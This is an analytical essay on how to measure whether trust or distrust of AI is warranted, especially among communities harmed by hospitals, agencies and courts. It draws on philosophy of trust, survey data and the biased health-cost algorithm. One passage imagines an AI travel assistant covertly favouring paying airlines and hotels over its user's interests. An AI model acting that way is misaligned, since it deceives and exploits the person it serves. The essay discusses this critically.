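# Measuring Warranted Trust in AI Among Communities Harmed by Institutions

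## Trust, acceptance and reliance: what is being measured

Hospitals, welfare agencies and courts now use artificial intelligence to sort people, advise them and help decide their cases. The organizations that deploy these systems often ask the public how much it trusts them. Most such studies measure trust and treat a low level as a problem to fix. Fewer examine whether the trust or distrust is warranted, meaning deserved. This distinction matters most for people whom institutions have already harmed, because they may know things about an institution that its managers do not.

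In an invented case, a hospital's emergency department installs an AI triage tool that reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and ranks patients by urgency. Patients may accept the ranking or ask a nurse to assess them instead. In Group A, 80% accept the ranking, compared with 50% in Group B, which this hospital has treated badly in the past.

The two percentages fit several explanations equally well. The hospital's managers might treat 80% as normal, attribute the 30-point gap to unfamiliarity, rumour or old grievance in Group B, and respond with a leaflet or a visit from outreach staff. But the gap could also reflect a fault in the tool. Perhaps its developers trained it on records in which clinicians had underrated Group B's pain, so that it now sends Group B patients to the back of the queue. In that case, a successful leaflet campaign would persuade people to give up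 a sound judgement. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that someone who notices an AI application continuing a form of discrimination can distrust it on that ground alone, without knowing how it works. It is also possible that Group A accepts the tool too readily, which would make 80% the wrong baseline.

### What an acceptance rate counts

Acceptance means agreeing to a system's use or following its advice. Reliance means acting on a system's output. Both are things people do, whereas trust is an attitude, and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) has long distinguished trust from both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that reviews of the field warn against inferring that something is trustworthy, or deserves trust, just because people depend on it. Use is narrower still and means operating a system, for example by typing a question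 into a chatbot. The triage nurse uses the triage tool, while the patient is only subject to it, a position that Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, call passive exposure and contrast with AI as a chosen tool.

Evaluators often combine trust, acceptance and reliance into a single score. This is a problem because people can easily show one without the others. Raw trust is how much people say they trust a system, or how often they accept it, whether or not it deserves trust.

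Suppose the hospital stops offering the option of a nurse, and the next emergency department is two hours away. A Group B patient with chest pain will submit to the tool whatever she thinks of it. She relies on it without trusting it, but the hospital records her as accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that circumstances can force people to rely on those they distrust, though they still try to keep those they distrust at a safe distance. The patient might, for example, bring a relative to argue with the ranking.

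Many people also use chatbots without strongly trusting them. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reported that 25% of Americans had used an AI tool for health information, but only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. Many had other reasons for using it. Of people who had used AI this way in the previous 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), which covered the same survey of more than 5,500 adults. In a separate survey by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 18% of users gave the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment as a major reason. Roughly 2 in 10 had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider in the past, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). This last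 group's use of chatbots is evidence about their doctors at least as much as about the chatbots.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They knew that the AI made mistakes, but they could ask it questions in private, without anyone judging them for asking.

Trust without use is just as common. Angus Reid Forum USA's *AI in healthcare trust declines* (2026) reports that, of 1,043 Americans surveyed in 2026, 44% said they trusted AI in healthcare and 14% said they used it there. So at least 30% of respondents trusted it without using it.

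Refusal is not a clear sign of distrust either. A patient who asks for the nurse may just want to talk to somebody. A biomedical researcher interviewed for *Deserved Trust* objected to colleagues who blamed distrust for every refusal to join a study, when some families are making an informed decision that fits their values. Acceptance can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may put great trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. A man who already believes his cough is trivial will accept a low ranking even if it was assigned at random.

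### Trust as accepted vulnerability

The acceptance rate does not measure the risk in trust, which comes from accepting vulnerability to another's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for trust. The person who trusts must be able to accept being vulnerable, usually to betrayal, must rely on the other party to be competent at the task, and must rely on them to be willing to do it. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the reaction that a failure warrants. We have grounds to feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, rather than just disappointed, as we are when an alarm clock breaks. Deciding whether a triage tool can betray anyone, or only the hospital behind it can, requires a theory of trustworthiness.

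Past some point, the more a person monitors and constrains another, the less they are trusting them. One of the most regular findings about AI in medicine is that people want human oversight of it. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. *Americans Open to AI in Healthcare but Want Human Oversight* (Pasquini, 2026) found a similar wish in a Pew Research Center survey. People who accept AI on these terms may be placing much of their trust in the clinician.

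Trust also depends on who is being trusted, and to do what. A Group B patient might trust the hospital to set a broken arm but not to rank her fairly in a queue. A question such as "Do you trust AI in healthcare?" doesn't specify a task. When a survey does, the answers differ by task. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), an average of 43% of respondents across its member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, were confident that AI in government would tailor services better to individual needs, 35% that it would treat people fairly, and 32% that it would protect their personal information.

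*The cycle of distrust in health policy and behavior*, a study of the Bedouin of the Negev desert in Israel, describes trust as people actively and willingly making themselves vulnerable to powerful others. That vulnerability is unequal. Patients in Group A and Group B both stake their place in the queue on the triage tool, but Group B has more experience of losing it.

### Distrust, mistrust and having no view

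Half of Group B did not accept the tool, but they should not all be called distrustful. Philosophers broadly agree that a person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them, and that distrust involves a criticism as well as a decision not to rely. A worker who does not ask a colleague for help because the colleague is busy has not insulted them, but the colleague would have reason to mind being distrusted. On Katherine Hawley's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, to distrust someone is to decline to rely on them for something while believing that they are committed to doing it. Critics have found counterexamples, such as a financier who bets that borrowers will default but does not seem to distrust them. Still, the account captures what matters in the triage case, where a Group B patient who distrusts the tool thinks that the hospital owes her a fair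 ranking and will not give her one.

Many people are unsure whether they trust or distrust. About a quarter of responses to the OECD's questions about AI in government were neutral or "don't know". *Beyond Trust*, a study of political attitudes that drew on 13 surveys in 11 countries, found that 20–40% of the public held no coherent trust attitude. A score that groups together all answers other than trust counts these people as distrusters.

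"Mistrust" is harder to pin down, since researchers who distinguish it from distrust do so in conflicting ways:

- *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* follows two earlier writers, Marsh and Dibben, for whom mistrust is the belief that another party will not act in one's best interest and distrust is an expectation of harm.
- *Development and psychometric validation of a multidimensional institutional trustworthiness scale* describes mistrust as diffuse and rooted in historical experiences of oppression, and distrust as something that misinformation often causes or worsens.

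Under the second scheme, an analyst who labels Group B's refusals "distrust" has therefore already half decided, by the choice of word, that somebody misinformed the group. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust* (Richmond, Anderson and colleagues) reviews the field and finds no consensus on how to define or measure any of these terms. It is safest to use "distrust" for any expectation that a person, institution or system will fail in what it owes, whatever produced that expectation, and to keep "mistrust" for the established health-research term. Medical mistrust is the belief that health care providers or institutions act against one's interests. *Medical Mistrust* (Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio, 2025), an analysis of 95 articles, argues that it is different from low trust. It includes suspicion and negative emotion, which scales that cover only trust do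 not measure.

### Communities with a history of institutional harm

Institutional harm is the injury, exclusion or exploitation of a group by a body with power over it, such as a hospital, agency or court. The nearest idea in psychology is institutional betrayal, which *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?* defines as wrongdoing, by act or omission, against people who depend on the institution for care and services. A hospital can therefore wrong people by ignoring their complaints, and *Racial Discrimination as a Traumatic Bedrock of Healthcare Avoidance* lists dismissed symptoms and poor responses to whistleblowers alongside careless misdiagnosis.

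Betrayal in this sense is common, even among college students describing their worst experience of health care, so a bad experience alone does not make a patient part of a harmed community. In such a community, people were harmed as members of the group, and the group shares the memory of that harm. Shukla and colleagues found that medical mistrust passes down through generations and through a culture, so a patient can hold it without having been mistreated herself.

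Black Americans are the group researchers have studied most, and the standard example is the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Harms to Indigenous peoples include colonisation and exploitation in medical research. Institutions have also harmed benefit claimants through software. Gilbert and Zandermann describe how the Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect possible benefit fraud, until a court ruled that it had unlawfully combined data from different sources. The court warned of a "chilling effect" on people's willingness to share data.

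People with psychiatric disabilities often complain that institutions don't believe them. *Institutional injustice* drew on interviews with 77 people from marginalised groups who had experienced mental health problems. It found that institutions had not believed them, had not listened to accounts that differed from the accepted ones, or had disregarded parts of their identity. Some withdrew from formal services out of fear. Transgender and queer people often complain of being excluded. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021), who are organisers of the group Queer in AI, say that researchers, companies and governments have long shut marginalised groups out of developing, deploying and overseeing technology. For example, a triage tool designed without transgender patients in mind may have no way to record the hormones they take.

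These communities overlap, and people within each one differ in income. Shukla and colleagues report that socioeconomic status shapes medical mistrust regardless of race. Group B's 50% is an average over people with different histories, some of whom have no grievance against the hospital.

### Why institutions track raw trust

Raw trust is a popular measure partly because it is easy to ask about and goes along with adoption. In the survey that Angus Reid Forum USA describes, 88% of people who used AI in healthcare trusted it, compared with 38% of those who did not use it. A single survey cannot show how much of that gap exists because people who trust AI are more likely to use it, and how much because using it makes people trust it. Gilbert and Zandermann, who found a similar pattern in Britain, think that both happen and reinforce each other.

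Adoption is often the goal of measuring trust. The OECD recommends tracking attitudes partly because public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it had reviewed. Gilbert and Zandermann's paper is subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption", and its central figure is the 38% of UK adults who named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier. Firms also have a commercial interest in adoption. SAS, which sells analytics software, describes trust in its *Data and AI Impact Report* as what "enables AI to scale responsibly". Vaidya reports that patients are more open to AI than providers assume, which is welcome news for hospitals.

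It is reasonable to want people to adopt a tool that works. If the triage tool catches heart attacks that nurses miss, the refusals in Group B lead to deaths. The better advocates of adoption also want the trust to be deserved. Gilbert and Zandermann call for "justified trust" and say that marketing or persuasion alone cannot produce it. When a UK commission on regulating AI in healthcare reported in September 2026, the head of the Health Research Authority said that AI's success "will depend on public trust". The commission's proposals, set out in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), included supervised trial periods for new models and continuous monitoring afterwards. These are requirements for the technology, and a trust score can rise even if nobody meets them.

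Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reported for the news site Axios that trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% among 1,522 US adults after pollsters showed them 65 real examples of AI at work. All the examples were positive, such as a tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. The article presents the result as an opportunity for the technology to "win broader trust". The examples may have corrected respondents who had underrated AI, but they didn't make any AI system more accurate or fair, and 65 well-chosen failures might have lowered trust instead.

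The hospital could do the same with Group B, and its acceptance rate might climb while the tool ranked patients exactly as before. Whether that counts as success depends on whether an evaluation should reward higher trust or trust that fits what the system deserves. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites researchers who favour the second aim, and cautions against simply lowering trust, which may lead people to avoid a system altogether. Richmond and colleagues would instead make health institutions more trustworthy, rather than raise trust in them as they now behave. If the aim is higher trust, the hospital succeeds once Group B reaches 80% acceptance, but judging whether that trust is deserved requires checking how well the tool ranks Group B's patients.

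## What makes an AI system and its operator trustworthy

Trustworthiness means deserving trust for a stated purpose and for stated people. An audit of the triage tool could establish how accurately it ranks Group B's patients, but that alone would not show that the tool or the hospital deserves their trust, because most philosophers think trustworthiness requires something besides reliability. The main accounts differ over what else it requires. Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind, so it is unclear how well any of them applies to software.

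### Five accounts of trustworthiness

Annette Baier argued that goodwill separates trust from mere reliance. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, were only relying on him, since he did not keep those habits for their sake. Similarly, customers who keep using a shop after someone has poisoned the food there may only be relying on poisoners' fear of the new security guards.

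Confidence tricksters are a problem for Baier's account, because they rely on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The account also seems too demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we arguably trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes her. The triage tool has no goodwill toward anyone, so on Baier's account only the people behind it could be trustworthy.

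The political scientist Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. He argued that trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going, so they count the other person's interests among their own. This explains trust between people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain. The usual counterexample is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He reliably serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. The philosopher Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, uses one of Hardin's examples against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, the merchant Trifonov and an army officer profit together from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they had an arrangement.

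Software has no interests of its own, but hospitals and vendors do. A hospital loses least by ignoring patients who cannot go elsewhere, and a vendor wants to keep the hospital's business, which patients do not control. If the next emergency department is two hours away, Group B has little of the leverage that would make either party trustworthy in Hardin's sense.

Katherine Hawley argues that people are trustworthy in some respect if they keep the relevant commitments, whatever their motives. These commitments may be implicit, unwelcome or attached to a role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the idea with someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but the person who brings them has not committed to providing them. A triage nurse, by contrast, commits to ranking patients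 fairly when they take the job. The AI researcher Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who base their definition of warranted trust on a similar idea, call such a commitment a contract.

Andrew Kirton objects to Hawley with the case of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The veteran trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while enlisted men like him were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept their commitment, and he felt betrayed. Patients can feel similarly betrayed by a hospital that follows its own rules exactly, if those rules put them last.

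Jones proposes that B is trustworthy to A in some domain if B is competent there and would treat A's counting on B as a compelling reason to act. Such a reason is hard to outweigh, though an emergency might outweigh it. Jones thinks this explains why goodwill and conscientiousness both look like trustworthy motives, since each leads people to treat another's dependence as a reason. Someone who helps out of fear, by contrast, responds only to the threat and stops helping once it has gone. The definition also explains why it can be hard to be trustworthy to someone from a very different culture. A nurse may be willing to help a patient from such a culture but fail to recognise when the patient is counting on her, or for what.

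In another of Jones's cases, a spy has joined the command of a genocidal army. Two sides count on the spy for opposite things, so being trustworthy to one requires being untrustworthy to the other. Jones accepts this and concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Her account has more difficulty with trust that the trusted person never learns about. A patient may trust a records clerk who doesn't know she exists and so cannot respond to her dependence on him. The triage tool fits the account even less well than the clerk, since it cannot treat anything as a reason. A user can tell a chatbot that she is counting on it and get a suitable reply, but the reply does not show that the chatbot weighed her dependence in any deliberation.

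Onora O'Neill puts "trustworthiness before trust" in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament. She argues that trust is the response, and trustworthiness is what we have to judge. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work from Britain's national assessment of university research, lists competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters" as the things to look for. An insurer could meet all three criteria by openly announcing that it will refuse every claim the law allows, then doing so skilfully and consistently, but no policyholder would trust it to pay for her care. O'Neill can reply that paying for care is the relevant matter and that the insurer is not reliable in it. That seems right, but the verdict then depends heavily on who decides what the relevant matter is.

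Her checklist fits software better than the other four accounts do. Engineers can test a triage tool's competence and reliability directly, but honesty applies more naturally to the people who describe what the tool does.

### Whether software can be trusted or only relied on

Several philosophers conclude that talk of trustworthy AI is a mistake. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out their argument in order to resist it. They argue that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it, and that AI systems meet none of these conditions. On this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the terms no more apply to them than colours apply to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European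 Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense". Another critic, Mark Ryan, would speak only of reliable AI.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) warn in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that moving trust from people to technical artefacts can obscure the moral responsibility of the people and institutions involved. For example, if the hospital tells a Group B patient that the tool ranked her last, she may never learn who chose the tool.

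Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise as too centred on human psychology. They also object to one way of extending Hawley's account, which needs no motives, to machines. On this proposal, a machine's commitments come from its designer's plan, so a cancer-diagnosis AI is "committed" to finding tumours in the way its design lays down. But a system designed so poorly that it cannot recognise the simplest tumours would still work as designed. It would therefore keep all its commitments and be as trustworthy as a rival that finds those tumours. A defender of Hawley might say that any cancer-diagnosis AI is committed to finding simple tumours because of the kind of thing it is. Simion and Kelp answer that design plans belong to particular products, not to general kinds.

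Their own account rests on functions. An artefact has a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions, and often a second function, which comes from its history. Knives have the function of cutting partly because earlier knives benefited their users by cutting, which helps explain why there are still knives. Both functions set norms for the artefact, and where the norms conflict, those from history prevail. An AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet these norms, and the context determines what degree is enough. On this account, the bad cancer-diagnosis system is untrustworthy, because finding tumours is part of what explains why people keep making such systems.

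On this view, a system's function also explains which virtues it needs. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring AI should give applicants an explanation because they need one to improve their scores, but that a diagnostic AI can be trustworthy without explaining much to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. This conclusion is too hasty for patients with a history of mistreatment. A Group B patient may have no use for the technical details, but to contest her ranking, she needs to know which facts about her affected it.

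Zanotti and colleagues defend the word "trustworthy" in a different way. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core. Both require more than reliability, and both arise where the person who trusts is vulnerable. For AI, the additional requirement is a set of ethical features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. One of their examples is software for detecting skin cancer, which has matched or beaten human performance in testing, although some algorithms did significantly worse on dark skin. This disparity doesn't show that trustworthiness requires more than reliability, because worse performance on dark skin is a failure of reliability for some patients, and Ryan could describe it without mentioning trust. Their other point about the software is stronger. If nobody can reconstruct how it reached a wrong diagnosis, it is unclear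 who should answer for the error, and better average accuracy would not settle that.

Organisations raise a similar puzzle, since a hospital has no feelings either. Hawley argued in *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017) that the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability does not have the same significance for collectives as for individuals. If she is right, Group B needs to know what the hospital has committed itself to and whether it keeps those commitments, but not whether its managers wish them well.

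### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) links trust in an AI assistant to trust in its developer. The paper, whose authors all worked at Google, is about assistants that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, most of which did not yet exist. It argues that trust in an assistant is justified if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. According to the paper, meeting these conditions requires a developer with the competence to build a capable assistant, and with the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

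An AI assistant can be competent without being aligned with its user's interests. It may be very good at booking holidays but favour the airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to its users. The user thinks of it as a helpful friend and cannot easily find out otherwise, because the developer knows what the system optimises for and she does not.

Manzini and colleagues give three replies to the charge that trust in machines is a category error. First, people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or checked it. Second, people experience some relationships with AI as trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Third, reliance in the philosophers' sense requires predictable behaviour, and AI systems are often unpredictable. The first reply is the most persuasive. The third is weak, because unpredictability is a reason to rely on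 a machine less and doesn't show that trust is the right attitude instead.

Users can rarely judge competence or alignment for themselves, so Manzini and colleagues call for evidence at three levels:

- At the level of design, developers should test assistants rigorously, including how people interact with them, and monitor them after release.
- At the level of organisational practice, developers should publish how they assess risks and give internal testing to teams independent of those who build the product.
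- At the level of third-party governance, regulators, auditors and professional bodies should hold developers to account and give users a way to seek redress.

They argue that internal practices are not enough because developers have competing commercial aims. A company also improves its reputation as soon as it signs a voluntary pledge, and often faces few consequences for breaking it. Even with evidence at all three levels, the documents suggest trustworthiness but do not prove it.

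This account is about users, but the emergency patient does not use the triage tool. A tool could be aligned with the hospital's interest in short queues and the nurse's interest in a calm shift while serving the patient badly. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests an assistant should match, which is the main dispute in the triage case.

### The model, the operator and the overseer

A Group B patient may trust or distrust at least three things: the model that produces the ranking, the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), and the overseers, such as regulators, auditors and courts, that can inspect or stop either one. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates patients' trust in their provider, in the AI and in the health system.

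Suppose the triage model is equally accurate for everyone. It ranks patients using their symptoms, medicines and addresses, and the hospital passes these records to an immigration agency. No test of accuracy would reveal a problem, but an undocumented patient has a good reason to stay away. Baier illustrates this kind of failure with a well-meaning babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. She is untrustworthy because she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. Similarly, the patient entrusted her records to the hospital for treatment, and the hospital used them for something else.

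Accuracy can even increase the danger, because a more accurate transcript could reveal more to a prosecutor. Sagona and colleagues point out that in US states with restrictive abortion laws, clinicians may not feel free to discuss every option if an AI tool is recording and documenting the conversation.

Some complaints concern both the model and its operator. Sagona and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealthcare by the families of two elderly patients who died. The families allege that the company used an AI model with a 90% error rate to deny patients necessary care, and that it kept using the model because it knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If the allegations are true, a better model would fix the errors, but policyholders would still be dealing with a company that had been willing to profit from those errors.

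Overseers matter because patients mostly have to deal with strangers. Manzini and colleagues explain that some philosophers use "confidence" to mean reliance based on outside safeguards, such as professional certification and the law. A patient who knows nothing about her doctor's motives can still have this confidence, provided the safeguards work for people like her. The Dutch court that ruled against the SyRI fraud-detection system gave benefit claimants some reason to trust the courts, but not the agencies that had used the system. Overseers also have to work out whom to hold responsible. One company may develop an AI model, another may turn it into a product, and a hospital may then deploy it, so each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

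### An algorithm that predicted cost well and need badly

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores qualified. Sicker Black patients received the same scores as healthier white patients. Sagona and colleagues explain that this happened because the algorithm used health care costs as a proxy for need, and less money is spent on Black patients even when their health is worse.

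To illustrate with invented figures, suppose hospitals spend $2,500 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients. The programme for extra care admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Black | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |
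| Black | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

All three predictions are exactly right, but a Black patient needs one more illness than a white patient to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of about that size. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

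The algorithm met its contract to forecast spending but not the contract that patients cared about, which was that extra care would go to the people who needed it most. An evaluator who checked only its cost forecasts would have found little wrong.

The case is awkward for Simion and Kelp, who tie a system's function to whatever explains its continued existence. If health systems kept buying the algorithm because it forecast their spending, then forecasting spending was arguably its function, and it performed that function well. Simion and Kelp could reply that such tools exist to find patients who need care. But then someone has to decide which benefits, and whose, determine the function, and Simion and Kelp's account gives harmed patients no special say in that decision.

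The researchers and the manufacturer made a fairly simple repair. After they retrained the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. Developers now have toolkits for comparing a system's performance across demographic groups, and the European Union has written parts of its approach to trustworthy AI into law through the AI Act. Such toolkits and laws help only if someone checks the right quantity. A developer who used a toolkit to compare errors in predicted cost could have approved the 2019 algorithm. In 2025, Sagona and colleagues still saw a risk that AI systems would reinforce discriminatory medical practice without careful design and regular audits.

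### Trustworthy for what, and to whom

Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness has to be trustworthiness *to* somebody. Zanotti and colleagues think not, since it makes sense to call a person trustworthy without saying who might trust them. Jones defines trustworthiness relative to a person and a domain. The cost algorithm is evidence for Jones's definition, because a health system planning its budget could trust it but a Black patient with four chronic conditions could not. Calling it "trustworthy" without qualification would have misled the patient.

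Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell describe trustworthiness as a relation that people experience, and deny that a system becomes trustworthy by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and they want developers to work with communities over the long term. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, give another reason to doubt that one standard will suit everyone. The Yoruba word that translators use for trust, *gbekele*, means dependability, while the Tswana word *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Proof that a tool is accurate is more directly relevant to *gbekele* than to *tshepa*.

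Their criticism of compliance is fair, but abandoning properties altogether would be a mistake. A hospital could hold friendly meetings with Group B for years while its tool kept sending them to the back of the queue. To show that the group's trust was misplaced, someone would need to establish a fact about the tool that was true regardless of the relationship.

A claim of trustworthiness has to specify the purpose, the group and the trusted party, because a model can be trustworthy when the hospital using it and the regulator overseeing it are not. "The hospital's AI is trustworthy" is too vague to test. An auditor could compare the model's urgency rankings with what later happened to patients to see whether they are as accurate for Group B as for Group A. The auditor could also check data-sharing agreements to see whether the hospital uses Group B's records only for treatment, and case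 files to see whether the regulator acts on Group B's complaints.

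## When trust or distrust is warranted

Suppose the hospital replaces its triage tool, and an independent auditor finds that the new one ranks Group B's patients as accurately as Group A's. Half of Group B's patients still ask for a nurse instead. The audit is good evidence about the tool, but whether those patients are making a mistake depends on what makes distrust warranted. Researchers use "warranted" in several ways.

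The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "warranted" both to justified trust, which is rational given good evidence, and to well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something trustworthy. A person can have either kind without the other. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers and identifies two definitions of "warranted trust": one requires that what the user thinks the system can do matches what it can do, and the other requires that the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the causal definition for "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" trust.

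Treating these ideas as one hides the possibility that Group B's distrust is both reasonable and mistaken. Separating a causal test, an evidence test and an accuracy test helps show how it can be both.

### Three tests of warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes a causal test for warranted trust. It defines trust in relation to a contract, such as a commitment to rank patients by medical urgency. A model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they perceive it as capable of doing so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. This trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that the person's trust would change if the model became better or worse at keeping the contract. Otherwise, it is unwarranted. Distrust is likewise warranted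 if the model's inability to keep the contract causes it. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by altering a model and measuring whether people's trust changes accordingly.

Taken literally, this test is very easy to pass. It requires only that some possible change to the model would affect the person's trust, and almost anyone would stop trusting a triage tool that began sending heart attack patients home. A useful version has to specify a realistic change. For example, it could test whether a patient's trust would fall if the tool started to underrate the urgency of one patient in ten.

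Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a model's trustworthiness can cause trust. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the model reaches its outputs and finds that its reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as shown by test results, use in the field or an expert's opinion, and is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Both are hard for an emergency patient to form, because she cannot see how the tool weighs her symptoms and rarely learns where in the queue she should have been. Her trust or distrust can reflect the tool's quality only if she learns about it in some other way, such as from an auditor she believes.

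A person's attitude passes the evidence test if it fits what they have reason to believe. Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to choose based on what they know, which may be very different from an objective assessment of the risks. On his account, a rational person roughly estimates how likely someone is to be trustworthy and revises that estimate as new evidence comes in.

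Philosophers disagree about whether people must be able to give their reasons for their trust to be warranted. Internalists think the reasons have to be accessible to the person who trusts, while externalists think it is enough that a reliable process produced the trust. Externalists point out that people often respond to signs too subtle or numerous to list, including body language and veiled forms of oppression. A patient who has spent years watching receptionists deal with her neighbours may be right that a receptionist is brushing her off, even if she can't explain how she knows. But externalism requires too little of people whose distrust comes from prejudice, because they don't have to examine it. The evidence test is best understood as requiring patients to have reasons, but not to present them in a form that a complaints department would accept.

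Under the accuracy test, trust is calibrated if its level matches the actual trustworthiness of its object. *CRiDiT* (2026), for instance, subtracts a system's estimated trustworthiness from a person's trust in it and counts the trust as well calibrated if the gap is within a set tolerance, which should be smaller when the risk is higher. If a patient thinks a tool is right 95% of the time and it is right 85% of the time, she overtrusts it by ten percentage points.

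Whether a person should trust a model depends on its accuracy for people like her. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often for some kinds of case than for others. Someone who knows which kinds those are can tell when to believe the model, which isn't possible from the overall figure alone.

Benk and Sokol object that calibration assumes a known right answer and a stable benchmark. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool deserved trust about distance, but distance turned out not to matter most. Triage raises a similar difficulty, because if a triage tool ranks a patient as urgent and she recovers after immediate treatment,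 her recovery does not show whether she would have deteriorated in the queue. An auditor can still estimate the tool's accuracy across many patients, but the estimate depends on judgements about who needed care most urgently.

### Cases in which the tests disagree

The three tests often give different results for the same attitude.

| Attitude | Causal test | Evidence test | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
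| Trust in a good tool because its interface looks polished | Fails | Weak support at best | Can pass |
| Trust in a good tool after tossing a coin | Fails | Fails | Can pass |
| Distrust of a good new tool after mistreatment by the hospital | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| Distrust of a faulty new tool after mistreatment by the hospital | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |
| A doctor's excessive trust in a good tool after seeing a summary of its training data | Can pass | Fails | Fails |

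Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two tend to go together. But if a user trusts the model because of the interface, making the model worse would not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted. Mehrotra and colleagues use a well-designed shopping website to make the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

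The evidence test is harder to apply here. A user who knows that well-funded developers tend to make better models has some reason to be impressed by a polished screen, but it is a poor reason because improving an interface costs a vendor much less than improving a model. Jacovi and colleagues cite research in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

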